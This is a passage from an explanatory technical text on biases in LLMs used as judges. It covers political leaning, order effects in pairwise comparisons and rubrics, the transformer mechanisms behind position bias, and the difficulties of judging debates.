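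Their other measure, "Helpfulness Consistency", rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The name is misleading because the measure averages the helpfulness of individual answers, so a model that helped one side fully and the other only partly could still score well. Phan and colleagues show that a leaning in tone can be changed after pretraining, but the success of their remedy doesn't establish what originally caused the leaning.

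### From classifiers to judges

The hate speech results do not transfer directly to an LLM judge. Feng and colleagues' classifiers learned their task from tens of thousands of labelled examples, and the partisan text affected how they learned it. A prompted judge usually gets instructions but no labelled examples. It also has to decide which argument is better, which can't be looked up the way the price of water in Flint can.

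In *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) studied a task closer to judging a debate. They gave prompted models speeches from the European Parliament and asked how each speaker had voted. GPT-4o was right 88.49% of the time for the liberal Renew group, 86.07% for the far-right Identity and Democracy group and 66.21% for the Greens. So prompted models' error rates also differ across political groups, but the differences don't match the left-wing leaning found with questionnaires.

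Some of the inequality may have nothing to do with ideology. Llama 3.2 was much better at identifying votes in favour than votes against, which would help it with groups that usually vote in favour. It scored 88.94% for the Socialists and 47.40% for the far left. Guessing a speaker's vote wrongly is also different from judging that they argued badly.

These studies show that neither a questionnaire score nor overall accuracy is enough to rule out political bias in a judge. For example, if each side deserved to win half of the debates, a judge with 80% overall accuracy could be right in 90% of the debates the left-wing side should have won and only 70% of those the right-wing side should have won. The right-wing side would then wrongly lose three times as many debates as the left-wing side.

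## Preference for the first or second of two answers

In pairwise judging, an LLM judge compares two answers, and a researcher can test for position bias by swapping their order. Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 with a then widely used method for comparing chatbots and introduced a measure called the conflict rate.

### Eighty questions in both orders

The 80 questions came from the Vicuna benchmark, which has nine categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. For each question, the researchers had answers from Vicuna, ChatGPT and Alpaca. The judge, either ChatGPT or GPT-4, scored two answers from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the higher-scoring answer won. In the prompt, the researchers told the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment.

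Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Let vᵢ be the verdict on pair i (a win, tie or loss for Vicuna) when Vicuna's answer comes first, and vᵢ′ the verdict when it comes second. For N pairs,

Conflict rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[vᵢ ≠ vᵢ′],

where 1[vᵢ ≠ vᵢ′] equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. The verdicts refer to the answers, so picking the same place both times is a conflict, and so is a win that turns into a tie.

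| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90% | 42 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |

When ChatGPT judged its own answers against Vicuna's, Vicuna won on two questions when its answers came first and on 66 when they came second, so someone could make Vicuna look much better or much worse just by choosing the order. At least 64 of those 66 wins disappeared when Vicuna's answer came first, so nearly all the verdicts that changed with the order were better for Vicuna when its answer came second. ChatGPT also preferred the second answer when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca. Vicuna won 30 questions when first and 72 when second, and that difference of 42 accounts for every verdict that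 changed with the order.

GPT-4 showed a weaker preference, for the first answer. It judged Vicuna better than ChatGPT on 41 questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 19 when it came second, a difference of 22. But swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 questions. The other 15 changes either cancelled each other out or were between a tie and a loss for Vicuna, so part of GPT-4's inconsistency had no clear direction.

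### Why close pairs produce more conflicts

When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, whose answers it rated much lower, its verdict changed with the order of the answers on only four questions. Wang and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference between the two scores. GPT-4's verdict often depended on the order when the scores were within one point of each other, and was fairly stable when they were at least three points apart.

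A judge that is equally biased on every pair can still change its verdict more often when the answers are close in quality. Suppose it always adds one point to whichever answer comes first. If the answers deserve 8 and 7.5, the better one wins by 9 to 7.5 when it is first and loses by 8 to 8.5 when it is second. If they deserve 8 and 5, the better one still wins by 8 to 6 when it is second.

A conflict rate therefore depends on the pairs of answers as well as on the judge, so rates from different collections of answers are not directly comparable. The problem is also worst when two chatbots are close in quality, which is when a judge would be most useful, because people need little help to see a large difference.

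### Preference, instability and disagreement with people

Researchers often use "position bias" to mean three different quantities. Net preference is how much more often a judge picks one position than the other. Instability is how often its verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. Disagreement with people is how often it picks a different answer than human readers do. The table shows three invented judges that each compare 100 pairs of answers in both orders and must always choose a winner.

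| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place wins in both orders | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Second place wins in both orders | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Same answer wins in both orders | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Conflict rate | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Share of all verdicts for first place | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Agreement with people | 74% | 74% | 60% |

Judges A and B contradict themselves equally often, but only B favors one position. A's contradictions are split evenly between favoring the first answer and favoring the second, so it picks each position in exactly half of its 200 verdicts. Checking only that total would miss A's problem with order.

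The agreement figures assume that people side with A and B on 54 of the 60 pairs that these judges decide consistently, which gives 108 matching verdicts. On each of the other 40 pairs, one of the two verdicts matches the human choice, so agreement is (108 + 40) / 200 = 74%. Judge C is consistent on every pair, but its verdicts match the human choices least often.

Verdicts also vary by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare two strong answers to each of 29 questions, repeating every comparison 50 times with the answers in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict on that question, and for each judge the share was above 20% on eight questions. Because the order varied between repeats, this figure mixes chance with the effect of order and is not a conflict rate.

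Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first-place answer on 72% of the questions. The two results are hard to reconcile. If Yagubyan recorded which answer won, the 72% may only mean that one set of answers was better. If Yagubyan recorded which place won, a fair judge with a clear favourite would go against its own majority about half the time, because its favourite would keep changing places. Repeating the comparison separately in each order would distinguish the effect of order from chance.

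### Four remedies

Wang and colleagues tested their remedies against human judgments. Three of them independently labelled each pair of Vicuna and ChatGPT answers as a win, tie or loss, and the team treated the majority label as correct. The table shows how often each judge matched that label.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then reasons | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Reasons first, then scores | 56.5% | 52.6% |
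| Reasons first, average of three runs | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Reasons first, average of six runs | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Reasons first, three runs in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| The same, with people deciding a fifth of the pairs | 73.8% | 71.3% |

**Asking for reasons before scores** is the simplest change. The original prompt asked for scores first, so the judge's explanation could not inform them. Wang and colleagues reversed the order, then had the judge write three explanations, each with scores, and averaged the scores. Together, these changes lowered ChatGPT's conflict rate from 82.5% to 35.0%.

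In a later paper, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four newer judges with and without written reasons. When the judges gave scores, they were more accurate without reasons in 30 of 40 comparisons. For example, when scoring two answers in one prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was right 76.8% of the time without reasons and 72.1% with them, though the difference for GPT-4o was only half a percentage point. Reasons usually helped when a judge had to name the winner directly.

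The 2025 study computed each score as an average of all the scores the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. A model that has written out its reasons tends to be nearly certain of one score, so the probabilities carry less information about close calls. Asking for reasons loses less information for a developer who uses only the final score the model writes.

**Averaging the scores from both orders** counters a judge's preference for the first or second answer. Suppose answer X scores 9 when it is first and 7 when it is second, while answer Y scores 8 when first and 7 when second. X wins 9 to 7 when it is first and loses 8 to 7 when it is second. X wins overall because its average is 8 and Y's is 7.5. Wang and colleagues averaged six scores per answer, three from each order.

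GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 52.7% to 62.5%, but six runs without balancing the order of the answers had already raised it to 60.9%. Balancing the order added 1.6 points for GPT-4, little more than one question out of 80, and 3.1 points for ChatGPT. The results support the combined method much better than they support balancing the order alone.

The individual human labellers matched the answer key 71.7% of the time on average. The comparison with GPT-4 slightly favours them, because each labeller's own vote helped decide the majority answer used as the key. A fourth person would probably have scored lower.

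**Counting conflicting verdicts as ties** works for judges that name a winner without giving scores. An answer wins only if the judge picks it in both orders. The rule is cautious but can leave few wins. It would turn 66 of ChatGPT's 80 verdicts comparing Vicuna's answers with its own into ties. Those ties would show only that ChatGPT's choice changed with the order, and people might still see a clear winner.

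Another reason to let evaluators report ties themselves is that forced choices cannot reveal how often two answers are equal, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge*. For example, evaluators who pick A 60% of the time and B 40% may have a preference every time, or they may consider half of the pairs ties, prefer A in 30% of all pairs and B in 20%, and split the ties 60:40.

**Sending hard cases to people** requires a way to find them. Wang and colleagues took the six runs for each pair and measured how mixed the verdicts were, using entropy:

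H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over wins, ties and losses, and p is the share of the six verdicts with that result. Six wins give an entropy of 0. Three wins and three losses give log 2 ≈ 0.69, and two of each result give log 3 ≈ 1.10, the maximum. People then decided the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy, or 16 out of 80.

GPT-4's agreement rose to 73.8%, above the human average, but the people's majority verdict was also the answer key. If the 16 pairs left to people were therefore correct by definition, GPT-4 matched people on 43 of the 64 pairs it still decided, or 67%. The method is a sensible way to spend a limited budget for human labels, but the result doesn't show that GPT-4 itself had reached human level.

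### What swapping cannot repair

Swapping the order of two answers cancels a preference for the first or second position because each answer benefits once. It does not cancel a preference for something in the answer itself, such as its length, which is the same in both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of news articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. When they held all summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary's share fell to 57%.

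If a judge picks the same position before and after the two answers are swapped, it has chosen each answer once, so its verdicts don't show which is better. The second judgment is still useful because the first alone would have looked decisive.

A judge can also prefer the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) removed the estimated effect of order from the verdicts of 21 judges and combined the results into one ranking of chatbots. That ranking did not fit people's preferences on prompts in languages other than English, but a ranking fitted to the judges' verdicts on those prompts did. The judges' remaining error was related to the kind of prompt, and swapping the order of the answers would not have revealed it.

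### How judges compared in 2026

Recent measurements still find large order effects in some judges. Zarei and colleagues took four models' summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, equalised their lengths, and compared them in 1,200 pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. They ran the test twice, once with the article before the two summaries and once with it after. The percentages below are shares of all 1,200 pairs.

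| Judge | Article before: first place won twice | Article before: second place won twice | Article after: first place won twice | Article after: second place won twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.25% | 1.00% | 7.17% | 25.50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.67% | 17.33% | 10.17% | 35.75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.42% | 11.67% | 8.42% | 40.17% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.25% | 5.92% | 11.33% | 12.33% |

Adding the two figures for each layout gives conflict rates from 24% to 53%. GPT-OSS-120b with the article last is a real example of a judge like Judge A. It contradicted itself on almost 24% of the pairs, nearly equally often in each direction.

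When the article was moved, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from strongly favouring the first summary to favouring the second. In seven of the eight rows of results, the judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article. A claim that a model prefers the first answer is therefore incomplete without a description of the prompt's layout.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't tell two summaries apart. That fits the earlier finding about close pairs, but their own evidence for it is weak, because the pairs on which judges contradicted themselves were only negligibly more similar in wording and structure than the others. This doesn't refute the explanation, since two summaries can differ in wording and structure and still be similar in quality.

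Allowing judges to answer "Equal" usually didn't help by itself, although it should if judges fall back on position. The conflict rate, the share of pairs with different verdicts in the two orders, rose in six of eight settings because judges often answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its conflict rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% because the extra option in the prompt changed which of the two summaries it chose.

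The best results came from combining the "Equal" option with having the judge first analyze each summary in writing on four criteria, such as coherence and informativeness. This cut conflicts by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without either addition. Part of that reduction only reversed an earlier increase, since judging criterion by criterion had usually raised conflicts. Compared with a plain forced choice, using both additions reduced conflicts in seven of the eight settings. In the other, GPT-4o-mini with the article first, the conflict rate was 36.0% with both additions and 28.0% with the plain forced choice.

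The combined method also made judges much less decisive. They answered "Equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues had no human labels, so nobody knows whether people would also have called those summaries equal.

Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on pairs of news summaries, this time allowing ties. They counted the pairs on which each judge was biased and reported what share of those pairs favored the first summary and what share favored the second. These percentages can mislead because the number of biased pairs differs from judge to judge.

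| Judge | Biased pairs | First place won twice | Second place won twice | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost three times as many biased pairs as GPT-4o-mini, though the two judges favored the second answer in similar shares of them (87% and 83%). If each judge saw all 1,000 pairs in the main dataset, Haiku chose whichever answer came second both times on 79% of them, GPT-4o-mini on 27% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 7%. DeepSeek's net preference was so small that Zhang and colleagues called the model effectively unaffected by position.

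None of these three judges favoured the first answer. Cai and colleagues found that current models differ in the direction of their preference as well as its strength. They collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks, with every comparison in both orders, and some judges preferred the first answer while others preferred the second. All the judges in these studies were older, smaller or cheaper models, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

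### The order of scores and criteria

A judge that scores one answer at a time doesn't compare two answers, but it may still have to choose from a list, because many prompts include a rubric that describes what an answer must do to earn each score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of the scores in the rubric affects the judge's choice.

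If most answers deserved a 4, a judge with no position bias could still pick the fourth option most of the time on a rubric listed from 1 to 5. To remove this effect, Xu and colleagues used ten orders of a five-point rubric. Five were rotations of 1-2-3-4-5, such as 2-3-4-5-1, and five were rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Each score appeared twice in each place, so an unbiased judge would pick each place 20% of the time across the ten orders.

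When judging news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma 3 27B picked the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time. All three judges had the same prompts, so these differences come from the models.

Small shifts in scores can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers to each prompt in two ways, using either ten runs with the rubric in its standard order or one run with each of the ten balanced orders. The top candidate differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, because at temperature zero a judge gives almost the same whole-number score each time one order is repeated, and two candidates can easily get the same score. Even so, a developer who trains a model on the top-ranked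 answers would use different text depending on how the answers were ranked.

Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, as in the 2023 study. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, weakened the bias by about a third. Averaging over several orders also helped, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Where averaging brought a judge closer to human scores, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did.

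The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a judge scored a text on several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest shift for a single criterion was 0.80 points. Shuffling the list of scores does not correct for this effect if the criteria stay in the same order.

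### Estimating the effect of order

Instead of cancelling the effect of order, a researcher can estimate it and subtract it. Cai and colleagues give each chatbot i a quality score sᵢ in the eyes of a particular judge, and give the judge one number b for its preference between places. The log odds that the judge prefers chatbot i's answer to chatbot j's are

log(p / (1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ + ab,

where a is 1 if i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. A positive b means that the judge prefers first place. The difference in quality keeps its sign after a swap and the preference for a place changes sign, which makes it possible to tell them apart.

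Suppose the log odds of choosing i are 4 when i is first and −2 when it is second. Their average, 1, is the difference in quality, and half the gap between them, 3, is b. A judge without the preference would choose i with a probability of about 73%.

Averaging the two probabilities gives a different answer. Log odds of 4 and −2 correspond to probabilities of 98% and 12%, which average to 55%. The right chatbot still comes out ahead, but by much less than it should. The distortion grows with b, so averages from a strongly biased judge and a nearly neutral one aren't comparable.

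The model can also be used to estimate b without showing any pair twice. Suppose the judge compares chatbot X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, and always sees the first-named chatbot's answer first. The three differences in quality add up to zero, so the three log odds add up to 3b. This is useful for old datasets in which each pair was shown in only one order.

Cai and colleagues then adjust the judges' shared ranking to match a limited number of human comparisons. They tested the method on verdicts from five judges that were sensitive to answer order. They kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons and added eight artificial judges that chose the first answer 90% of the time. The corrected ranking stayed close to human preferences, while methods that ignored order got much worse.

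The correction assumes that each judge has one fixed preference for the first or second answer. That assumption can fail badly across prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1's preference reversed when the article moved, so an estimate of b is safe to use only with the layout that produced it. In simulations where b varied from pair to pair, the method became less accurate but still did better than using the human comparisons alone. The method estimates the quality of chatbots over many questions, so if a judge picks whichever answer comes first in both orders on a single question, it cannot determine which answer was better.

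## Why position matters inside a model and when it stops mattering

Order affects an LLM's output partly because of how the network passes information between tokens. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A list of numbers represents each token, and in every layer an operation called attention updates that list by mixing in information from other tokens. For tokens i and j, the network computes a score zᵢⱼ for how relevant j is to i, then converts the scores into weights:

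aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ).

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so token i receives a weighted average of the tokens available to it.

A model that is learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. A causal mask therefore limits the attention sum for token i to token i and the tokens before it. This means the first token is included in the sum for every later token, but its own sum includes only itself. The model chooses the next token from the numbers for the last token in the prompt, so a position influences the answer only through what it contributes to those numbers.

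### Why early text gains influence

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each one spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token is unchanged, the second is half itself and half the first, and the third is an equal mixture of all three.

In the second layer, the third token again takes a third from each position, but two of the things it is mixing are now mixtures themselves. The original first token reaches it by three routes, which add up to

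1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18.

The second token's share is 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18, and the third token's is 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18. After a third layer, the first, second and third tokens have shares of about 79%, 18% and 4%. The first token has the largest share even though attention was equal throughout and nothing about the words favoured it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that even when attention is unequal, the first token's share of influence approaches 1 as the number of layers grows without limit. The weights are never zero, so each layer moves some influence towards the start, and the mask prevents any from moving back. The proof assumes the network's parameters stay within fixed bounds, which keeps every weight above some minimum. It also assumes one attention operation per layer and leaves out residual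 connections, a standard part of real transformers.

### Why late text keeps some influence

Most models also have a position encoding, which makes attention depend on where tokens are as well as what they contain. One kind subtracts a fixed penalty from the attention score for each token of distance, so nearby text gets more weight. The more common rotary encoding, RoPE, rotates the numbers for each token by an angle that depends on its position. It also tends to favour nearby text, but less strongly.

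In a single layer, the penalty simply favours recent tokens. Over many layers, it competes with the effect of the mask. Wu and colleagues showed that the influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) e^(−mx),

where t is the depth and C(t + x, x) is the number of routes from that token through the layers. More distant tokens have more routes but a larger penalty, and influence peaks at about x = t / (e^m − 1). With m = 0.5, the peak is 15 tokens back at a depth of 10 and 31 back at a depth of 20.

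Residual connections also help preserve the influence of late text, because each layer adds the result of attention to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them. If each layer in the three-token example keeps half of the old content and takes half from attention, the tokens' shares of influence after two layers are about 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle token now has the least influence, so the profile is U-shaped.

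That U-shape doesn't last if the mix stays at one half. After ten layers, the shares are about 90%, 8% and 2%. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the mix vary from layer to layer. They proved that the causal mask moves influence towards the start as layers are added, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favour nearby text move it towards the end. The combination often produces a U-shape, though they don't claim that it always does. Their proof assumes that a later token's attention is never distributed further towards the start than an earlier token's, which was very nearly true in the models they checked. For unlimited depth, they also need bounds on the parameters. The first token's influence then dominates unless the weight on attention, summed over all layers, is finite.

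They measured the mix in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and predicted how much each position would influence the next word. They compared this with how much the model's output responded to small changes in each input token. The distance between the two profiles averaged 0.09, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means that all the influence is at opposite ends. It was 0.62 without residual connections and 0.60 with the mix fixed at one half.

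The mix came from trained models, so training could have contributed to the U-shape. But *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found a U-shape in untrained networks, with or without RoPE. The paper's formula assumes equal attention, as in the three-token example, and omits the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. In a small Qwen2 model, the gap between the most and least influential positions was about ten times larger after training.

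In the formula, however, the peak at the end covers a single token, and only training spread it over the last 10% to 15% of the text. A judge's prompt often ends with an instruction such as "Answer A or B", so the untrained peak would fall on the instruction and not favour the second answer. These theories also explain how a passage influences the output, which it can do without helping the model answer correctly. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and accuracy to future work.

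### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) documented the best-known effect of position on accuracy in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and they varied its place in the list. Accuracy was usually highest when that passage was at the beginning or end.

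GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20% depending on where the passage containing the answer appeared. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, the model did worse than the 56.1% it scored with no passages. It scored 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer, so the failure was in finding that passage among the others.

Liu and colleagues also found the U-shape in models without instruction tuning, so tuning alone can't be the cause. Models with an encoder, in which tokens can draw on both earlier and later text, were relatively unaffected by position when the input was no longer than their training inputs. That fits the causal-mask explanation, although these models also differed from the others in other ways.

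The U-shape isn't universal. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best when the answer was near the end. With long inputs, they often did better when the answer was in the middle than at the start.

Training data can also create or reduce the effect. In small networks that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch, accuracy was U-shaped only when the training examples had put the answer at the beginning or end. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that further training Mistral-7B on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long text greatly reduced the loss of information in the middle. The architecture seems to give a model an initial position bias that training can strengthen or weaken.

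### Removing the effect of order

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, tested the role of the mask by changing it in a trained model, Mistral-7B, which had to find one entry in a list of 50. They stopped the target entry from drawing on anything before it, as if it were first in the list, but only in layers 2 to 8. Attention to the target then rose in layers 15 to 20, where the model does most of its retrieval, even though the mask there was unchanged. Targets in the middle received almost as much attention as those at the beginning. The early layers must therefore have stored information about position in the numbers representing the tokens, and later layers responded to it.

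A more radical intervention makes the order of whole documents irrelevant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed two things in every layer. They allowed attention between documents in both directions, but kept the usual mask within each document so that its sentences stayed in order. They then replaced the documents' positions in the prompt with new ones based on relevance, as measured by the model's own attention scores, with the most relevant nearest. Since nothing in the calculation depends on the original order, the output doesn't either. The method needs no further training.

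For an LLM judge, the "documents" are the two answers. Wang and colleagues tested nine models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners. On the reasoning pairs, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points compared with ordinary judging in random order. On the full set, the change ranged from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 5.

Some of the reasoning gains look too large. Llama-3-70B scored 87.8% when the better answer always came first and 80.3% when it always came second, so a random order should give about 84%. The reported random-order score was 78.9%, lower than both. The new method scored 87.6%, 8.7 points above the reported random-order score but only about 3.5 above the average of the two fixed orders. For Llama-3-8B, a gain of 8.1 points almost disappears when measured against the same average.

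When Llama-3-70B answered questions from a set of documents, the method raised average accuracy by 1.2 points with 10 documents and lowered it by 2.0 with 20, so its benefit is mostly consistency. It took about twice as long as ordinary processing for judging and eight times as long for 20 documents. The method also has to be built into the model's calculations, so outside users of a commercial model can't apply it.

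### Scale, language and thinking mode

Newer models are much less sensitive to position on questions with right answers, even without such changes. The October 2026 study *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* tested eight models, from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion. The researchers took about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and put the correct answer at A every time, then at B, C and D. Their measure is the highest of the four accuracies minus the lowest:

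Δ = max(accuracy) − min(accuracy).

If a model scores 80%, 76%, 75% and 78%, Δ is 5 points. The table gives Δ for six of the models, tested in English without thinking mode. Some prompts contained five worked examples, and some asked the model to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with examples | Step by step | Step by step, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
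| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The 56.9-point gap is the difference between placing the correct answer at A and placing it at B. It appeared only when the smallest model was given examples and answered directly, so the examples probably caused much of it. The researchers point out that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed.

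Larger models usually had gaps of a few points, but size did not reliably predict the gap. Qwen3 32B's gap averaged 3.8 points over the four kinds of prompt, less than DeepSeek-V4's 4.6, although DeepSeek-V4 has about 50 times as many parameters. When the prompt contained no examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models.

The option letters always appeared in alphabetical order, so the test can't distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A. Δ also compares averages, so it doesn't change if moving the correct answer makes a model lose 100 correct answers and gain 100 others.

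Gaps were often larger outside English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3 32B's gap was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic, but 2.6 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's gap was at most 3.4 in all five languages. A small gap in English is therefore weak evidence that the same model has a small gap in another language.

The researchers also repeated the "lost in the middle" test with 20 documents. Most models still had a U-shaped curve, but a shallow one. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for the smallest model and between 2.1 and 3.5 for the others. With 500 questions, a gap of 2.1 points amounts to only about ten questions, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance.

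In thinking mode, position made almost no difference. The researchers tested this with only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and V4 already had little bias on multiple-choice questions without thinking. They also examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. In about two thirds of these, the model had failed in ordinary mode to reconcile conflicting documents or to identify the most relevant one. Thinking seems to help by making the model compare all the documents before it answers.

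### Why this does not settle the matter for judges

If a model can work out that the answer to a multiple-choice question is 42, it can choose 42 wherever that option appears. But a judge comparing two texts of similar quality may have only weak grounds for choosing between them, as with the close pairs on which GPT-4 often changed its verdict.

The same preference for first place can therefore have almost no visible effect in one task but change the result in the other. Suppose being first adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing an option and being second subtracts 0.5. If the content gives the right option log odds of 5, the model chooses it with a probability of 99.6% when it is first and 98.9% when it is second. If the content gives the better of two essays log odds of only 0.2, the probabilities are 67% and 43%, so swapping the order changes the likely winner, a bias that a test on easy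 questions would miss.

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence that position can affect a model less in mathematics than in judging which response people prefer. They tested DeepSeek-R1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, on questions with ten options and on pairs of responses that people had ranked. In mathematics, it scored 97% normally and 96% when the correct answer was last. On one set of ranked pairs, it agreed with people 60% of the time when the better response came first and 85% when it came second. On three other sets, the gap ranged from 3 to 11 points.

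Reasoning probably still helped. DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't produce a long chain of reasoning, scored 39% and 93% on the same pairs where DeepSeek-R1 scored 60% and 85%. But reasoning may also have introduced a weakness. When the researchers inserted a phrase about stopping to think between the two responses, DeepSeek models favoured the second response more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treat earlier text as reasoning and later text as the conclusion.

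DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and newer judges are often better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half for 21 judges. The difference was 0.192 for Qwen3 8B and 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had predicted that three newer thinking models would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did not, although DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the two models nearly immune to position in the October study. The settings may have differed, but doing well on questions with right answers doesn't guarantee low position bias as a judge.

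A score near zero would not guarantee stable verdicts either, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-OSS-120b's reversals nearly did so in one of the layouts that Zarei and colleagues tested.

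## How judging a debate differs from comparing two answers

Researchers can test a judge for position bias by swapping the order of two independent answers, but this doesn't work for speeches that reply to each other, like Ana's and Ben's in the debate on school uniforms. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates between LLMs and did not swap the speeches when one speaker had replied to the other, because the exchange would have stopped making sense.

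In a debate, position can mean the order of the names in the final question or the order of the speeches. A researcher can swap the names, and a judge should ignore their order because it has nothing to do with who argued better. The order of the speeches may properly affect the result, because it determines which arguments each speaker could answer and who could reply.

Debates are also long. Those in Liu and colleagues (2024) average 1,575 words, and the transcribed competition debates in *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) average about 15,000 tokens. A judge has to keep track of which points each side answered and which it dropped.

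Each debater defends a fixed side of a claim, often about politics or religion, and the judge may lean towards one side before reading the debate. Carro and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge 12 back-and-forth debates on each of 145 contested questions, with different pairs of models debating. On average, the same side won 85.9% of the debates on a question, compared with about 61% if verdicts were random. The question being debated seems to have affected the verdicts more than which models were debating, though this isn't all bias, because some sides are easier to defend.

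Finally, a debate question such as "Should schools require uniforms?" usually has no known right answer, so researchers have to use somebody's verdict in place of the answer key that a multiple-choice question has.

### Audience votes as the answer key

Liu and colleagues took their verdicts from debate.org, a website that has since closed. One user argued for a claim such as "Preschool is a waste of time" and another argued against it, in up to five rounds with one speech each per round. Other users then voted on which debater had made more convincing arguments, behaved better, used more reliable sources and written more correctly, or voted for a tie. Liu and colleagues used only the votes on convincing arguments.

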